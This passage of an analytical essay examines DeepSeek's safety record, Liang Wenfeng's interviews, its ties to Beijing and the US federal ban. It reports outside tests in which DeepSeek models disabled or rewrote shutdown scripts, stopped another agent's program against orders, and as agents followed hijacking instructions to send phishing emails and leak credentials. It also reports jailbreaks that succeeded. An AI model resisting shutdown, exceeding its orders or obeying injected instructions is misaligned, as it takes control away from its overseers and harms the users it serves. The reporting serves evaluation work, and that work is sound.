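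Guo reportedly joined ByteDance for as much as 100 million yuan a year. A vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin group denied the figure, and nobody had confirmed the move by mid-April, according to Ferra, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. Other labs had the same problem. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes Chinese companies competing fiercely for one another's AI specialists and researchers at Google and OpenAI. One researcher Tencent recruited from Singapore left in under nine months.

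In 2024 Liang said that the people he hired often wanted to do research more than they wanted money. The departures are some evidence that DeepSeek cannot rely on this. When MiniMax and Zhipu listed and their shares rose, DeepSeek's employees began to ask what their unpriced options were worth, according to LabIndex. Liang started working on a valuation at about that time, and the June funding round set one. He had evidently concluded that interesting research would not be enough to keep everyone.

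But most people did stay. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors, and at least 15 of them appear in the V4.1-Flash author list 20 months later. Guo and the other three people LabIndex named are not on that list. DeepSeek marks nine of the listed researchers and engineers, about 2%, as having left. That understates turnover, because anyone who resigned before working on the model isn't listed. Some people are also listed only by their initials, perhaps to make them harder to recruit, so outsiders can't follow them from one paper to the next.

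## What the interviews left out: safety and the state

Liang told Yu a good deal about how DeepSeek might reach AGI, but neither interview covers what could go wrong if it succeeded. In the full texts, Liang does not promise to test models before release, hold back a dangerous one or keep AI under human control. He also makes no promise about dealing with the government, and Yu did not ask about any of these subjects.

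AI safety was already a public issue when Liang gave his first interview. Two months earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

A few of Liang's remarks come close to discussing AI safety. When Yu asked about his business model in 2023, he said he hoped even a small app could use large models cheaply, so that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. Many people who worry about AI share that concern, but he mentioned no other danger. In 2024, while explaining why parents in Guangdong had come to value education, he said that even driving a taxi might soon stop being a way to earn money, presumably because of self-driving cars.

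ChinaTalk noticed the same gap in DeepSeek's mission statement, which mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. ChinaTalk's later essay adds that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting of May 2026. This omission is more revealing than the earlier ones because Liang chose the subjects for most of the meeting.

Liang made no promises about safety or the state in the interviews, so DeepSeek's later conduct can't be judged by whether it kept his word. Readers can still compare that conduct with other labs' practice, outside testers' findings and the company's later promises, and call DeepSeek careless if it does badly.

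### What DeepSeek promised and published

In December 2024, five months after the second interview, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes them, and Longterm Wiki has a copy. The signatories promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do. The text closely resembles the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The commitments give DeepSeek a baseline on safety that is separate from Liang's interviews.

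DeepSeek released R1 a month later. It published its main evaluation of the model's safety only in September 2025, with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a group that included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*. But R1 was "relatively unsafe" without extra risk controls. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, made every model give more harmful answers, and the open models were the most vulnerable.

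DeepSeek was frank to publish this about its own product. Its remedy was to advise developers who build services on open models to add similar controls, tech360.tv reported. That leaves the controls to whoever downloads the weights, and someone who wants harmful answers won't add them.

DeepSeek may have tested its models privately for more serious risks. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the company had evaluated such risks internally. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the results.

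When V3.2 appeared in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any safety testing, according to Shakeel Hashim's article *The problem with DeepSeek* in Transformer. Hashim accepted that DeepSeek might have done the tests without saying so, and he thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He still objected, because nobody can recall published weights, so a lab has to recognise a dangerous model before releasing it. His example was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and it still circulates widely although its original host withdrew it.

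DeepSeek may therefore have kept the testing part of its 2024 commitment, though outsiders can't check whether it did. It kept the transparency part for R1 but, if Hashim is right, not for V3.2.

Few Chinese labs did much better. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a policy for severe risks, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral, and the institute concluded that the problem was global.

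DeepSeek published its own framework on 3 December 2026, in the same policy summary that set out its rules for releasing weights. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Liu Xiaojie explains that this distinguishes a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does so readily. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek can delay a model, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities if the risks are too high.

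An ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs, supervises the policy. Its members come from management and from teams such as safety, law, models and products, and it can invite outside experts if it sees a need. So the people who approve a release will mostly be DeepSeek employees.

Liu Xiaojie mentions for comparison that OpenAI had paused some internal training on safety grounds, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe conditions for releasing a model but none for training one. This may be a gap, because a model could escape its developer's control before release.

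### Outside tests

The best-known tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In September 2025 it compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

In one test, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the American models. Another test measured hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an agent instructions to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's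 models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

DeepSeek and CAISI agree that jailbreaks work on R1. They disagree on how well American models resist them, perhaps because DeepSeek compared R1 with models such as GPT-4o, while CAISI used newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Open weights alone probably don't explain CAISI's result, since one of the American models it tested, gpt-oss, also has open weights.

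CAISI was not a neutral judge. It ran the tests under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, celebrating American dominance over "adversary AI". But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by the announcement's tone, and DeepSeek's own paper reports results in the same direction.

CAISI evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). If its dangerous abilities lag by as much, it would fall below the top tier of DeepSeek's new policy.

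In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. The group used the public API and took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report. When Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had orders not to interfere.

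Fangcun's researchers blamed a drive to finish the job, which fits the drop to 2% better than an urge to survive would. They also found the new model safer than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems. The testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but the model came out on the 17th, so some of the early tests presumably used older versions. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

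Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the results did not show problems specific to DeepSeek. His colleague Dong Yinpeng traced such behaviour to reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, in which a model can discover strategies its developers never expected. In a game with clear rules this counts as skill, but elsewhere it can cross limits that people have set. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Dong argues that training alone can't prevent this and that models must also be monitored while they run. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, the people who would have to do that monitoring are often outside the company.

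A month later DeepSeek itself paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test V4-Pro for risks that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek promised not to change or veto the findings, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Concordia concluded that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, and that the August version was much safer than April's.

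But the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The 40% figure is the relevant one for anyone who runs the downloaded weights.

Other Chinese labs had also recently started using outside testers. Z.ai worked with Concordia in September, and Tencent hired Fangcun and the Israeli-American company Alice, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia had followed DeepSeek without a commission since 2025, when it began monitoring 15 developers for severe risks, according to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

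DeepSeek's policy came out within a week of the V4-Pro report and refers to red-line categories from a framework that the consultancy Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia also tested DeepSeek's model, which is a reason for some caution, although the published results are hardly flattering to DeepSeek.

### Liang and Beijing

Liang came closest to a political position in 2024, when he said that China should become a contributor and stop freeriding. He said that for thirty years Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to fall from the sky, when generations of a Western-led technical community had worked to create them. This ambition is patriotic, but unusual in acknowledging a debt to the West. He mentioned neither the Party nor any duty to the state. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* says a listener would be unlikely to think he wanted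 to be the "poster child" of Chinese nation-building.

Officials took an interest in him anyway. In January 2025 he attended a symposium that Premier Li Qiang held to gather comments on the draft government work report, the annual statement of policy, according to CGTN. In February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. None of this conflicts with the interviews, since Liang had never said he would keep his distance from the government.

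DeepSeek has come closest to the government's aims in its use of Chinese chips. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to build its next model, R2, on Huawei's hardware, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. He added that bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". ChinaTalk also found phrases such as "historic mission" in the transcript where he talked about breaking China's dependence on foreign hardware.

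If the transcript is accurate, the remark about noncompliant chips is awkward for him, since it suggests DeepSeek could get around American export controls. It also suggests DeepSeek supports Huawei partly by choice. At the same meeting he said the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk doubts he meant this literally and thinks he wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money carefully.

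Chinese regulators also use "safety" to mean control of political content. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China was testing companies' models with questions about Xi and other sensitive subjects, to check that the answers embodied "core socialist values", according to a Financial Times report that Jackson cites. That September Huawei and Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied, released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 they had trained to refuse politically sensitive material as well as harmful requests. They reported that it blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts. DeepSeek seems to have had no part in it.

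Liang and the government have so far agreed on openness. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Xi said in July 2026 that China must "encourage open source and openness", although the commerce ministry's October proposal could complicate this. Webster notes that observers had predicted a clampdown ever since R1, but the open releases kept coming.

### The ban in Washington

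American agencies began restricting DeepSeek within days of its becoming famous. A Pentagon agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Few federal employees seem to have tried to use it. The Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek by June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The same article repeats an American official's claim to Reuters that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services.

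The Department of Homeland Security's order replaced these separate bans with a rule that all federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on its technology, and remove them from their systems. The order does not cover national security systems. Contractors who find they have used DeepSeek in government work must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

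The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July 2026, but the department didn't publish it until October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June.) Agencies had 60 days from July to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so that period ended about four weeks before the public heard of the ban.

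Mullin's main reason was that the Chinese authorities could use what federal employees type into DeepSeek to help build up "actionable intelligence" about Americans. DeepSeek keeps users' information on servers in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access. The department also cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and it warned of possible malware and of inaccurate or biased answers, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

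These are risks, and Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* points out that the order does not establish that DeepSeek passed any government data to Beijing. CyberScoop adds that some of the privacy concerns apply to American models too. The data argument is strong against DeepSeek's app and API, but much weaker against a copy of the weights on an American server, which sends nothing to China. CAISI's hijacking results would be a better argument against those copies, since a model that obeys an attacker's instructions is a risk wherever it runs.

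Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, could hurt DeepSeek more. As of June 2026, the department had added no one since October 2025, the longest such gap, and would not comment on DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

### Why Liang may have said nothing

Critics can read Liang's silence on safety as indifference. He described AGI as DeepSeek's goal in both interviews but never asked whether reaching it might be dangerous. ChinaTalk suggests that he may simply worry less than others about the consequences. The missing tests for V3.2 fit this reading, as does the fact that DeepSeek went more than three years without publishing a policy on severe risks. But DeepSeek also published unflattering findings about R1 and paid for a test of V4-Pro that it had agreed not to censor.

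A more ordinary explanation is that Yu was writing about business. She asked about money, rivals and recruitment, and founders seldom volunteer the dangers of their product. DeepSeek was also a few weeks old in 2023, and in 2024 its models were well behind the frontier. This is probably enough to explain the two interviews, but it explains the 2026 meeting less well. By then models were much more capable, and Liang was setting out his whole route to AGI, including AI that develops its own successors. Investors wanted to hear about returns, but they would also have cared about a danger that could stop the product's release.

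The third possibility is that Liang was being cautious, since a Chinese businessman takes a risk when he discusses the state in public. Caution could easily explain his silence about the government, though he did tell Yu in 2024 that Chinese companies had neglected innovation for thirty years and that chip bans were his main problem. Caution is a poor explanation for his silence about the dangers of AGI, which were never a forbidden subject in China. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments there in 2024, and in November 2026 the government warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control.
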